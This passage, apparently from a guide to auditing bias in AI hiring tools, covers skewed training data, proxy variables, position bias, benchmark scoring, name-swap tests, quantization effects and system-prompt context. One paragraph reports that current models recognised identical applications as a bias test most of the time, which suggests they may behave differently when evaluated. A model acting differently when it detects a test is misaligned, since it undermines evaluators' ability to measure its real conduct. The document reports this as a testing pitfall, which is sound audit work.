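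An active minority of users produces most of the content on the web, and according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are over-represented in that minority. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues searched 12 public pre-training corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. In 11 of them, the share of documents in the dialect ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%. The other, a corpus of educational pages, contained even less.

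Even these shares overstate the coverage. Three native speakers read a sample from C4, a widely used web corpus, and judged that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect probably did not come from a native speaker. Some were social media posts by companies imitating the dialect. Adding more such text would increase the dialect's measured share without helping a model understand its speakers.

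Preparing the data can distort it further. *Taming Technical Bias in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Schelter and Stoyanovich, 2020) describes a common default that fills each blank with the column's most frequent value. Suppose 500 men and 500 women complete a form, but 25 men and 100 women leave the sex field blank. The default records all 125 as men, so the table shows 600 men and 400 women. Filtering by postcode can change the mix of ages and incomes. Dropping records whose names are missing from a pre-trained vocabulary can remove people with rare non-Western names.

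### A label that measured the wrong thing

A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. Often nobody has recorded what the organisation cares about, so developers use a substitute. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented a well-known case. American hospitals were using a program to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The program used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Patients with predicted costs above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment in the extra care.

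The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital from 2013 to 2015. The program looked fair when they compared patients' costs but not when they compared patients' health. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

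The explanation was that hospitals spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, to lower trust in the health system and to doctors' biases. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' need for care even though it predicted costs accurately.

To estimate the effect, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which is not known in advance, so the team also ran a more realistic experiment. They trained three new models on the same patient data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of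 the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The logistics company's interview ratings have the same weakness. They record what managers thought of applicants, while the company wants to know who would do the job well.

### Annotators and their disagreements

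People supply many labels, and the instructions they receive affect what they record. For one dataset, crowdworkers "translated" tweets from African American English into standard American English. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), the instructions also called for changes in vocabulary and formality. If a model responds differently to the two versions, the cause may be formality rather than dialect.

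A standard measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two linguistics students which of 500 web sentences they would remove from training data. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, as happens when both annotators give one particular answer to most items.

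Annotators can disagree even when they work carefully. The three native speakers in the study by Deas and colleagues agreed well on whether a text contained features of the dialect (κ = 0.75), but not on whether it portrayed speakers in a stereotypical or harmful way (κ = −0.02). A majority vote would have produced labels that looked firm despite this disagreement. Because speakers of the same dialect can disagree about what demeans them, recruiting one person from each affected group won't settle such questions.

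### What filters remove

Raw web text contains spam, pornography and abuse, so developers filter it before training. Some filters look for banned words, and others use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to score text for language, toxicity or quality. The web dataset C4 comes in versions with and without a banned-word filter. Deas and colleagues' document counts for the two versions imply that the filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those their software had identified as African American Language.

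However, the software was unreliable. The annotators found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts it was most confident about, and many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. The 37% therefore describes text that resembles the dialect, and some of it was offensive material that the list removed as intended. But the team also ran 16 newer filters on web text, and 13 of them were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

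The evidence from Stranisci and colleagues is more mixed than their conclusion that filters "systematically erase" marginalised groups. They ran four filters on web sentences. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. However, a list of hateful terms caught a slightly smaller share of the sentences about transgender people than of those about cisgender people. These rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show what share of all mentions the filters would remove. Two students who read a sample of the flagged sentences would have kept 88.5% of them, but the sample deliberately included many cases on which the filters and other moderation tools disagreed.

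Quality filters can select text for features unrelated to quality. In one experiment in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier learned to favour short texts because its examples of good writing were shorter than its examples of ordinary web text. A preference for short texts is harmless by itself, but a classifier can learn to favour a dialect or topic in the same way.

A filter can also improve benchmark scores while harming people the benchmark doesn't cover, so a developer who chooses filters by score may keep a harmful one. *FineVision* (2025) cites earlier work in which keeping only images with English captions raised scores on Western-centred tests but worsened performance for under-represented socioeconomic groups.

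### Synthetic data

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Those other models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their own training data, so rarer perspectives drop out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model trained on this text can acquire the biases of the model that wrote it, in exaggerated form.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin tested this in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) on a small model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 occupations. Then, in each of five rounds, they gave it the openings of biographies to complete and trained it on the results. After each round, the model had to choose between two occupations for biographies it had not seen. The team measured the gender gap by squaring the difference between men's and women's true positive rates in each occupation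 and averaging the results. This score rose from 13.2 before the first round to 15.8 after it, and was 19.4 after the fifth.

The team concluded that bias grows before damage shows up in other measures. The first round supports this, because the model's score on a general knowledge test barely moved, from 42.1 to 42.0. By the third round the score had fallen to 35.5, a drop anyone checking would have noticed. When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the gender gap peaked in the second round and was almost back to its starting point by the fifth, though accuracy had dropped from 80% to 72%. Synthetic data made this model more biased at first, but the experiment doesn't show that the bias keeps growing or that larger models behave the same way.

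Synthetic text can also be less biased than its sources. *BhashaKritika* (2025) generated training text in Indian languages from web documents and measured less bias in the output than in the originals. The Hindi output still showed bias on religion, race and gender, and the gender bias was strongest in stories.

Some developers use synthetic data to fill gaps in coverage. For *NameBERT* (2026), a program that guesses nationality from names, researchers used GPT-5 to invent up to 5,000 names for each nationality with fewer than 6,000. They divided the invented names among the training, validation and test sets. A good score on these names shows that the program's guesses match the nationalities GPT-5 assigned, not that it can identify the nationality of real people. Developers who fill gaps this way should test only on real cases.

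### Why balancing the data or deleting a column is not enough

Balancing the numbers of younger and older applicants in the logistics company's table would not correct the managers' ratings or remove what the base model learned before fine-tuning. Proskurina and colleagues gave every occupation the same number of biographies, yet training on the human-written text raised the gender gap from 10.3 to 13.2 before they added any synthetic text. They didn't balance the sexes, but even equal numbers of men and women would not equalise the words people use to describe them. Developers can also give scarce cases more weight, as Amsterdam did with a model that screened welfare applications, but weighting doesn't correct bad labels either.

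Deleting the protected attribute fails to remove bias because other variables still reflect it. In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus discuss this approach, called fairness through unawareness. A parole tool might drop ethnicity but keep the number of previous offences, which partly reflects biased policing. Most data carry some trace of such bias, so developers would have to either delete nearly everything or keep biased data.

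Suppose half of the company's applicants are women, and 40% of the women and 10% of the men have a career gap of over a year. Among people with a gap, 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 80% are women. If the assistant deducts ten points for a gap, women lose four points on average and men lose one, even though the assistant is never told anyone's sex. Several weak proxies, such as hobbies, first jobs and part-time work, can together predict sex more accurately than any one of them.

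A tester can look for proxies by training a simple classifier to predict the protected attribute from the remaining columns. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on new cases, proxies remain. The tester can then remove columns one at a time to see which ones affect the prediction. Finding a proxy doesn't show that the assistant uses it, or that it shouldn't. For example, a forklift licence may predict age and still be essential to the job.

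Ferrara proposes a second test for whether a model uses proxies. For each decision, the tester calculates how much every feature raised or lowered the score, then trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from those contributions alone. If the classifier succeeds, the model is treating the groups differently, even if they have equal selection rates. For example, a model might lower older applicants' scores for old qualifications and raise them by the same amount for long service.

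The company should keep the protected attribute in a separate, restricted file. If it deletes the attribute, it can no longer compare results between groups.

### Auditing a small table and a web-scale corpus

The table lists five checks in the order that usually saves the most work. For example, measuring proxies in a dataset has little point if its labels are useless.

| Check | Small labelled table | Web-scale corpus |
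|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Ask who collected the rows, when and why, and list every step that removed or changed any | Ask the developer for sources, dates, languages, filters and the share of synthetic text |
| Coverage | Count each group, and each group within each label, against the people the system will serve | Search for under-represented dialects and topics with software, and have speakers check what it finds |
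| Label validity | Compare the label with a second measure of the thing wanted, group by group | Pre-training text has no human labels, so examine the texts that defined "quality" and the instructions for rating answers in post-training |
| Annotator disagreement | Have several people rate the same cases and calculate kappa for each group | Ask for individual votes on post-training examples, and for the annotators' backgrounds |
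| Proxies | Predict the protected attribute from the other columns | Vary names, dates and dialect in questions to the finished model |

To check provenance, the company should count each group before and after every processing step. If people over 45 make up 20% of the original applications but 8% of the training table, the counts will show which step reduced their share. Schelter and Stoyanovich describe mlinspect, a tool that automates this for common data-processing software.

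Testers should compare the training data's coverage with the people who will use the system or be assessed by it. If the company expects 30% of future applicants to be over 45, 8% is too low, even if it matches past applicants. The 3,000 rows would include only 240 people over 45, and far fewer in any combination of age, sex and ethnicity.

Random sampling of a web corpus rarely finds text from small groups. If 0.007% of documents are in a dialect, a random sample of 10,000 will contain 0.7 of them on average, and a tester would need to sample about 1.4 million documents to expect 100 in the dialect. Software can search for likely examples, but the figures from Deas and colleagues show that people have to check the results before anyone relies on the count.

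To check its labels, the company could remove names and dates from 200 past applications and have new assessors rate them against agreed criteria. If older applicants' ratings rise more than younger applicants', the managers probably marked older applicants down. The new assessors may still guess some ages from the work history, so the check could miss some of the bias. The company could also compare ratings with later job performance, but only for the people it hired.

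Two or more assessors should rate each application independently, so that the company can also compare kappa between age groups. Lower agreement on older applicants would suggest that the criteria are harder to apply to longer careers. High agreement would not prove the ratings right, because assessors can share a prejudice. Kappa can also be low because nearly everyone in a group gets the same rating, so the company should report raw agreement alongside it.

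If the training corpus is closed, the company depends on what the developer discloses. Deas and colleagues could not examine the data behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, so they included public corpora that try to reproduce commercial ones. Testers can use such substitutes to decide where to look for gaps, but not to confirm that a particular model has them. If the developer releases its filters, a tester can run matched texts through them, such as two accounts of the same work history in different dialects, and see which they remove. If the developer discloses nothing, the company should record the data checks as not done, rather than passed, and test the model's behaviour towards those groups more thoroughly.

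## Testing the model on its own

A company could read every document in the training corpus and still not know how the finished model treats applicants. The developer also chooses what the training rewards, how the network processes text and how far to compress the model for release, and each choice can create or widen a gap between groups. To look for these effects, a tester sends prompts straight to the model, without the application's system prompt, documents or filters. If the vendor of the logistics company's assistant won't allow this, the company can usually test the same model through the model developer's interface, though without the vendor's fine-tuning.

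### What the training rewards

Because most training minimises average error, it can settle on a rule that suits only the largest group. In an invented case, a model has to learn how many points each year of experience should add to an applicant's score. The right figure is 2 points for 95% of applicants and 6 points for a group that makes up the other 5%. If the model can't tell the groups apart and both have similar amounts of experience, the figure with the smallest average squared error is

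0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 2.2

An estimate of 2.2 points a year is almost right for the large group but 3.8 points too low for the small one. Giving the groups equal weight would raise the estimate to 4, which is wrong by 2 points for everybody. The data contain no mistakes in either case. A developer who compares versions of the model by average error will choose 2.2 without noticing the trade-off, and Maghool and Ceravolo warn that the average can improve even while results within the subgroups get worse. The tester should therefore ask for error rates by group.

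Preference training can turn a mild preference into something close to a rule. The developer fits a reward *r* to people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with this formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]))

Suppose raters prefer a gentle answer to a stern one 60% of the time when the user is a woman, and have no preference when the user is a man. For women, the gentle answer then has a reward 0.41 higher. Training makes high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty β for moving away from the original model. If it ran to its theoretical optimum, the result would be

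new odds of A over B = old odds × exp([*r*(A) − *r*(B)] / β)

If the model starts with even odds of giving the gentle answer and β is 0.1, women would get that answer about 98% of the time and men 50%. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the calculation explains how post-training can have the large effects that Bone and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues measured, even when its examples look nearly balanced.

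### A candidate's place in the list

If a recruiter pastes in several CVs and asks for the best one, their order affects the answer in most language models, though it shouldn't. This is partly due to causal attention. Attention is a calculation in which each word draws information from other words, and causal attention limits each word to those before it. Words in the second CV can therefore draw on the first, but not the reverse.

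*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out how this adds up over a network's many layers. A simplified version has three CVs, A, B and C, each treated as a single unit that divides its attention equally among itself and any CVs before it. The table shows how much each CV contributes to the information at the end of the list.

| Layers | A | B | C |
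|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

In the second layer, the end of the list draws on B again, but half of B's information now comes from A. Wu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the first word comes to dominate as layers are added, whatever the text is about.

Position encoding, the method by which a model keeps track of word order, often pulls the other way by favouring nearby words. For one common type, Wu and colleagues calculate that the most influential word lies about

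*x*\* = *t* / (e^*m* − 1)

words back, where *t* is the number of layers and *m* is the strength of the preference for nearby words. Adding layers shifts the influence towards the start of the text, and a larger *m* shifts it towards the end. The team's experiments with small networks bore this out. The networks also showed the well-known "lost in the middle" pattern, in which a model makes better use of the beginning and end of a text than of the middle, but only when the training examples themselves favoured the first and last positions. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) adds that the remaining parts of the network give the same output wherever a document stands, which leaves attention and position encoding as the places in the architecture where the bias arises.

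None of this predicts which candidate a particular commercial model will favour. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs for jobs in 70 occupations. The models picked the first CV 63.5% of the time, and only one leaned towards the second. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found the opposite in four newer models, which were all more likely to pick the stronger CV when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first.

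A preference for one end of the list becomes a bias against a group when the order correlates with group membership. For example, sorting applicants by surname can separate ethnic groups, and sorting by graduation date separates older applicants from younger ones.

The tester can check for this by submitting every pair in both orders. Suppose a model is given 100 pairs, each with one man and one woman. In 60 pairs it picks whoever comes first. In the other 40 it picks the same person both times, a woman in 26 pairs and a man in 14. Over the 200 runs it chooses women 52 + 60 = 112 times, or 56%. But in the 40 pairs where order didn't change the choice, it chooses women 65% of the time. The tester should report both figures, along with the share of pairs in which the order decided, because a model that always picked the first CV would choose women 50% of the time overall and appear unbiased.

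Longer lists need more runs. Roy and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four candidates, but ten candidates can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Rotating a list of ten puts each candidate in each position once in ten runs. Repeating the rotation from a few random starting orders also changes which candidates are next to each other. If order still decides many cases, the company can have the model score each CV separately.

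Labels need the same care because they can make a model appear to prefer one gender. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman, the models chose A 52.3% of the time. This apparent preference for men disappeared when he alternated the labels between men and women.

### Question benchmarks

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, is one of the best-known bias tests for language models. A typical item describes two people, say a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old in a phone shop, and asks which one struggled with the new phone. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't indicate who struggled, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. Another version includes that information.

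For the ambiguous questions, the usual score is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × stereotyped answers / (stereotyped + opposite answers) − 1]

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no lean either way. Two hypothetical models, each answering 1,000 ambiguous questions, show how little information the score can provide.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Can't be determined" | 900 | 0 |
| Stereotyped answers | 80 | 530 |
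| Opposite answers | 20 | 470 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 0% |
| Bias score | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Model 1 rarely guesses, but its guesses usually follow the stereotype. Model 2 always guesses, and about half of its guesses follow the stereotype. Some researchers use the same name for a different score. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025), for example, counts any answer other than "unknown" as biased, which would score Model 1 at 10% and Model 2 at 100%. A model that always answers "unknown" would get a perfect result on the ambiguous questions but fail the questions whose text contains the answer.

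Developers have reported falling BBQ scores as progress. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) cites early reports on Google's Flan-PaLM and Anthropic's Claude models. Readers who see such a score in a system card, the report a developer publishes about a model, should look for the formula, the accuracy on both kinds of question and the results for each group. For the warehouse job, the questions about age matter more than the average across all categories.

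The way a tester reads off the answer also affects the score. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, didn't let their models write anything for the multiple-choice tests. They calculated how probable each model found each option, word piece by word piece, and took the geometric mean so that long options would not lose out:

score of an option = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₗ)^(1/*l*)

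where *l* is the number of pieces. By this method, models with up to 14 billion parameters gave almost no probability to "unknown" on BBQ. On another benchmark, SocialStigmaQA, they chose "can't tell" with near certainty. Someone who had run only one of these tests would have formed a confident and possibly wrong opinion of how cautious the models were.

### Association tests

A model can show no bias when asked about it directly and still make biased judgments. PsyPost's *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases* describes researchers who asked GPT-4 twenty times to rank moral violations by severity. It ranked them by physical harm and stated that gender did not matter, although its earlier judgments of particular scenarios had depended on gender. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues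 found that models that pass explicit bias tests still link social groups with stereotyped traits.

Their method borrows from psychology. The tester names two groups and has the model assign each word on a list to one of them. In an invented run with eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, the model gives "older people" six of the unpleasant words and two of the pleasant ones:

association = 6/8 − 2/8 = 0.5

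A score of 0 would mean that pleasant and unpleasant words were divided between older and younger people in the same proportions, and a score of 1 would mean that every unpleasant word went to older people and every pleasant word to younger people. The score also depends on which words the tester picked and which group came first, so the tester should vary both.

The task forces the model to divide the words between two groups, even if it would never link them to either one when writing freely. A high score is therefore a reason to test the model's decisions about those groups, but it can't replace that test.

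### Paired prompts

Paired prompts are perturbation tests run on the model alone, and they come closer to testing a decision. Studies that swap applicants' names in this way have produced conflicting results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) lists some that found models favoured white women, others that found models gave less favourable advice to women and minorities, and one that found bias against men.

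Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the reason in the tests themselves. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, accepted or ranked applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

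A result like this could also come from a test that isn't sensitive enough to detect a disparity. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to some of the rankings and tested whether their analysis recovered them. When they added a gap of 0.50 rank positions, the analysis measured 0.48, but it could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. Few audits include this check, though it takes almost no extra work.

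Current models often recognise a bias test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four applications that were identical except for the names and asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models also ranked the four applicants equal every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. The ties are therefore explained by the identical applications and are not evidence of how the models treat race. The researchers got usable rankings by mixing applications of different quality and giving each race an equal share of the strong and weak ones. The models mentioned a bias test in only 2% of their descriptions of these requests.

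Forbidding ties can also make a model look biased. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), seven of nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons when the instructions allowed it. When forced to choose, the models mostly took the first candidate, and the selection-rate ratio for one comparison fell to 0.39. That would look like severe discrimination under the four-fifths rule, but the gap disappeared once ties were allowed. A forced choice is still worth testing if the company will use the model that way, for example to fill a single vacancy. The tester then has to balance the order of the candidates before attributing a gap to their names.

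A single pair of names is poor evidence for or against bias. Roy and colleagues put 80 Indian names on each résumé and found no reliable overall difference between surnames linked to protected castes and tribes and other surnames, though individual scores could still be far apart. One model gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 each for an IT job, but after the researchers removed two qualifications from the résumé, it gave them 55 and 78. Other pairs differed in favour of the protected group, so a critic and a vendor could each find examples to support their case.

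The tester should also include pairs in which one applicant is better qualified. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score from a model called MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But when they asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted every version of the résumé every time, so a yes-or-no test on this vacancy would have shown no difference between any two names. Scores from 0 to 100 can detect more differences, but the models used the scale differently. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so a five-point gap may matter more in one model than in another.

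### Bias in directions nobody expected

A tester who looks only for harm to historically disadvantaged groups will miss some of the biases in current models. In Rozado's experiment, all 22 models favoured women, choosing them 56.9% of the time overall, although each CV appeared equally often under a man's and a woman's name. Adding a line that stated the applicant's sex raised the figure to 58.9%. The models' choices still reflected old stereotypes, since the preference for women was stronger in occupations that employ more women. When the models rated CVs one at a time, the gap between men and women was negligible.

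*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tilt in moral judgments. Its benchmark, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 scenarios in which the user confesses to bad behaviour, such as spending a partner's money, and asks whether it was reasonable. Several language models wrote the scenarios without mentioning gender, and other models checked them for hidden gender cues. The researchers then added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the start of each scenario and gave both versions to ten models. A model judge scored the replies for punitive words, empathy, blame and other features.

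In the scenarios about couples, men received on average 3.3 more punitive words than women, and replies to men put the whole blame on the user 23 percentage points more often. GPT-5.4 did so in 90.2% of replies to men and 67.9% of replies to women. Women received more empathy and more words that explained or excused the behaviour. A second model judge agreed on the direction of 97.5% of the gaps, and three human annotators who didn't know the user's sex mostly agreed with the scores.

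The size of the gap is harder to interpret because, in the scenarios about couples, changing the user from a man to a woman also changed the victim from a girlfriend to a boyfriend. The models may have been reacting to harm done to a woman as much as to wrongdoing by a man. In the public scenarios, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, only the user's sex changed, and the gap in full blame was smaller, at about 6 points. That is the better estimate of how the user's own sex affects the reply, though the two sets of scenarios also differ in subject.

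Post-training may be part of the cause. Si and colleagues compared versions of a small Qwen model and report that instruction training often increased harshness towards men. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning removed the gap. Rozado leaves the cause open, and nobody has yet traced the gap to particular training examples, so it is not established that developers overcorrected for bias against women.

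Favouring women on average does not protect every woman or harm every man equally. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favoured female candidates and disadvantaged black men. GenderBench, a set of tests for gender bias, also showed that models tend to treat women better, and that models from different developers behave much alike, so switching supplier may change little.

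Testers therefore need to record the direction of every gap and decide before testing that a large gap in either direction counts as a failure. A benchmark that counts only stereotyped answers doesn't record gaps in the opposite direction.

### Before and after compression

A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes up 16 bits. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. Using 4 bits cuts the memory to 4 gigabytes, which fits on much cheaper hardware. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds every parameter to one of them. Most answers stay the same after rounding, but where the model gave two answers nearly equal probability, a small shift can change which one it produces.

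Hua and colleagues compared ten models with 50 compressed versions of them on 13 sets of bias tests. The average scores often barely moved. Underneath, up to 21% of answers had switched between biased and unbiased, and on BBQ and an association test 13–14% had changed even where the overall score showed no significant difference. The researchers measured how undecided a model was with normalised entropy:

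*H* = −Σ *p* log *p* / log *K*

Entropy here is 0 when the model gives all its probability to one of *K* answers and 1 when it spreads the probability evenly among them. On BBQ, 21% of the answers with entropy above 0.66 changed after compression. Answers with entropy below 0.33 rarely changed on any test. Compressing to 4 bits caused four to six times as many changes in behaviour as compressing to 8 bits.

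Bias grew by up to 18.6% for some groups and shrank by up to 14.1% for others, and the pattern varied unpredictably between model families. *Fair-GPTQ*, which reworks results from an earlier study, reports that the largest increase in biased answers on BBQ was 9.4 points, for questions about age. On another benchmark, biased answers about Sikhs rose by 14.2 points. Hua and colleagues tested models that were small by current standards, but the larger ones were not consistently more stable.

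To check a compressed model, the tester gives the original and compressed versions the same questions and counts each answer that changes. In this invented example, each group has 500 questions.

| Stereotyped answers | About older people | About younger people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| New after compression | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Gone after compression | 15 | 45 | 60 |
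| After compression | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The total is unchanged, but stereotyped answers about older people have risen by 60%. Some answers change by chance from one run to the next, so the tester also has to run the uncompressed model twice and count the answers that differ. Only changes beyond that number can be attributed to compression.

Buyers often don't know which version of a model they are getting. A developer may publish results for the full model while a vendor runs a compressed copy to save money. The logistics company should ask its vendor what precision the assistant runs at and whether anyone has tested that version. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that vendors often compress the model's intermediate calculations as well as its parameters, so the vendor's answer should cover both.

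### Whether benchmark scores predict bias in use

Lum and colleagues tested whether a good benchmark score means less bias in ordinary tasks. Their benchmark gave a model an unfinished sentence such as "accountant is" and compared how likely the model was to continue with a male or a female word. For the more realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for people learning English. The benchmark and the tasks all used the same 40 jobs.

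They used three measures, where *m* and *f* are the shares of male and female results for an occupation, and *s* and *a* the shares that fit and contradict the stereotype:

neutrality = average of |*m* − *f*|

skew = average of (*m* − *f*)

stereotype = average of (*s* − *a*)

The choice of measure can change which model looks fairer. If one model makes 90% of nurses women and 90% of engineers men, it scores 0.8 on neutrality, 0 on skew and 0.8 on stereotype. A second model that makes 70% of both nurses and engineers women scores 0.4, −0.4 and 0 on the same measures. The first model is fairer by skew, even though its stereotypes are stronger.

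Across the nine combinations of measure and task, the rank correlation between benchmark and realistic results averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. The benchmark correctly identified the least biased of three sizes of Llama 2 in three of nine cases, the rate expected from guessing. Average correlations between the realistic tasks were also low, from 0.04 to 0.18, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write biased language exercises.

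This is good evidence against choosing a model by its benchmark score, but weaker evidence that benchmarks predict nothing. Each rank correlation is based on only seven models, so it would have to reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The models are also several generations old, and the study covers only gender and occupation. For skew and stereotype, Lum and colleagues counted the most negative score as the least biased, so a model that strongly reversed every stereotype would have ranked best. They don't want to abolish benchmarks, and they say that their own story-writing tasks are not fit for real purchasing decisions.

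Testing the model separately is useful even if benchmarks don't predict harm. A company choosing between three models can build a small test from its own work, giving each model the same invented warehouse CVs and the same plain instructions, and showing every pair of CVs in both orders. This compares the models on the task they will do, although details of the employer and the vacancy may still change the results once the application adds them. A public benchmark can help the company decide what to test further. If a model answered BBQ's questions about age poorly, that would be a reason to run more age tests on it, but good answers would not justify running fewer.

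Model tests are most useful for tracing the cause of a fault such as the company's age gap. The tester can compare results with and without the application or the managers' ratings, and can also compare the model before and after compression. If the gap appears only after compression, the vendor can go back to the full version. Each comparison changes only one thing, so the test doesn't have to predict how much harm the model will do in use. It has to be repeatable, and sensitive enough to detect the gap.

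## Testing the chatbot or other application built on the model

The recruiters at the logistics company use the model through an application, which combines their requests with the vendor's system prompt, any documents it has fetched and any notes it has kept from earlier conversations. A filter may also have altered the CV before it reaches the model. Each of these can create a gap between groups that the model alone treated evenly, or reduce an existing gap. Some can also hide a gap from a tester who looks only at the final answer.

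### The system prompt

Earlier studies found that a short instruction not to discriminate could remove most of the bias from a model's hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked when the prompt more closely resembled a real employer's. They gave models résumés with names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions.

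When the prompt contained little about the employer, four open models selected Black and white candidates for interviews at rates that differed by about 2 percentage points at most. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's details and they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but came back when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, but the gaps stayed about the same size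 after they deleted it. These results would have been hard to predict from the prompts alone.

The study covered two races and two sexes, its real résumés all came from information technology, and its prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. Newer models may also do better, since Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps in the five they tested. We can therefore infer little from the sizes of the gaps about an assistant that scores warehouse managers today. But the comparison within each model is strong evidence that context matters, because only the details around the résumés and the anti-bias instructions changed. A vendor that has tested its assistant with a one-line description of the employer should repeat the test with each customer's real prompt.

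The tester also has to check how many applicants the assistant accepts. Under the top-10% rule, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone, so Karvonen and Marks had to use an older version for that test. If an assistant accepts 98% of all applicants across two groups of equal size, the gap between their acceptance rates can't exceed 4 points, however biased the assistant is. Applications close to the cut-off are the most informative.

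A system prompt can also describe the user, so that a chatbot can adapt its answers to, say, students or nurses. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models with 50 such descriptions, including "Christian" and "socialist". They put the description in either the system prompt or the user's message, then asked the model to write about each of the 50 groups. A classifier scored the negativity of each text from 0 to 1. For each group the model wrote about, the team subtracted the lowest score across the user descriptions from the highest, then averaged these differences.

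In five of the six models, this average was higher when the description was in the system prompt, by as much as 0.335 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For example, the model accused centrists of defending an unequal status quo when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described centrists neutrally when the user gave the same information in a message.

The comparison is flawed because only the system prompt version included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". Some of the extra slant, perhaps most of it, may come from that instruction. The result is still a warning to vendors who write such instructions, but it doesn't establish that moving the same words into the system prompt increases bias.

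Neumann and colleagues also had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. When there are no ties,

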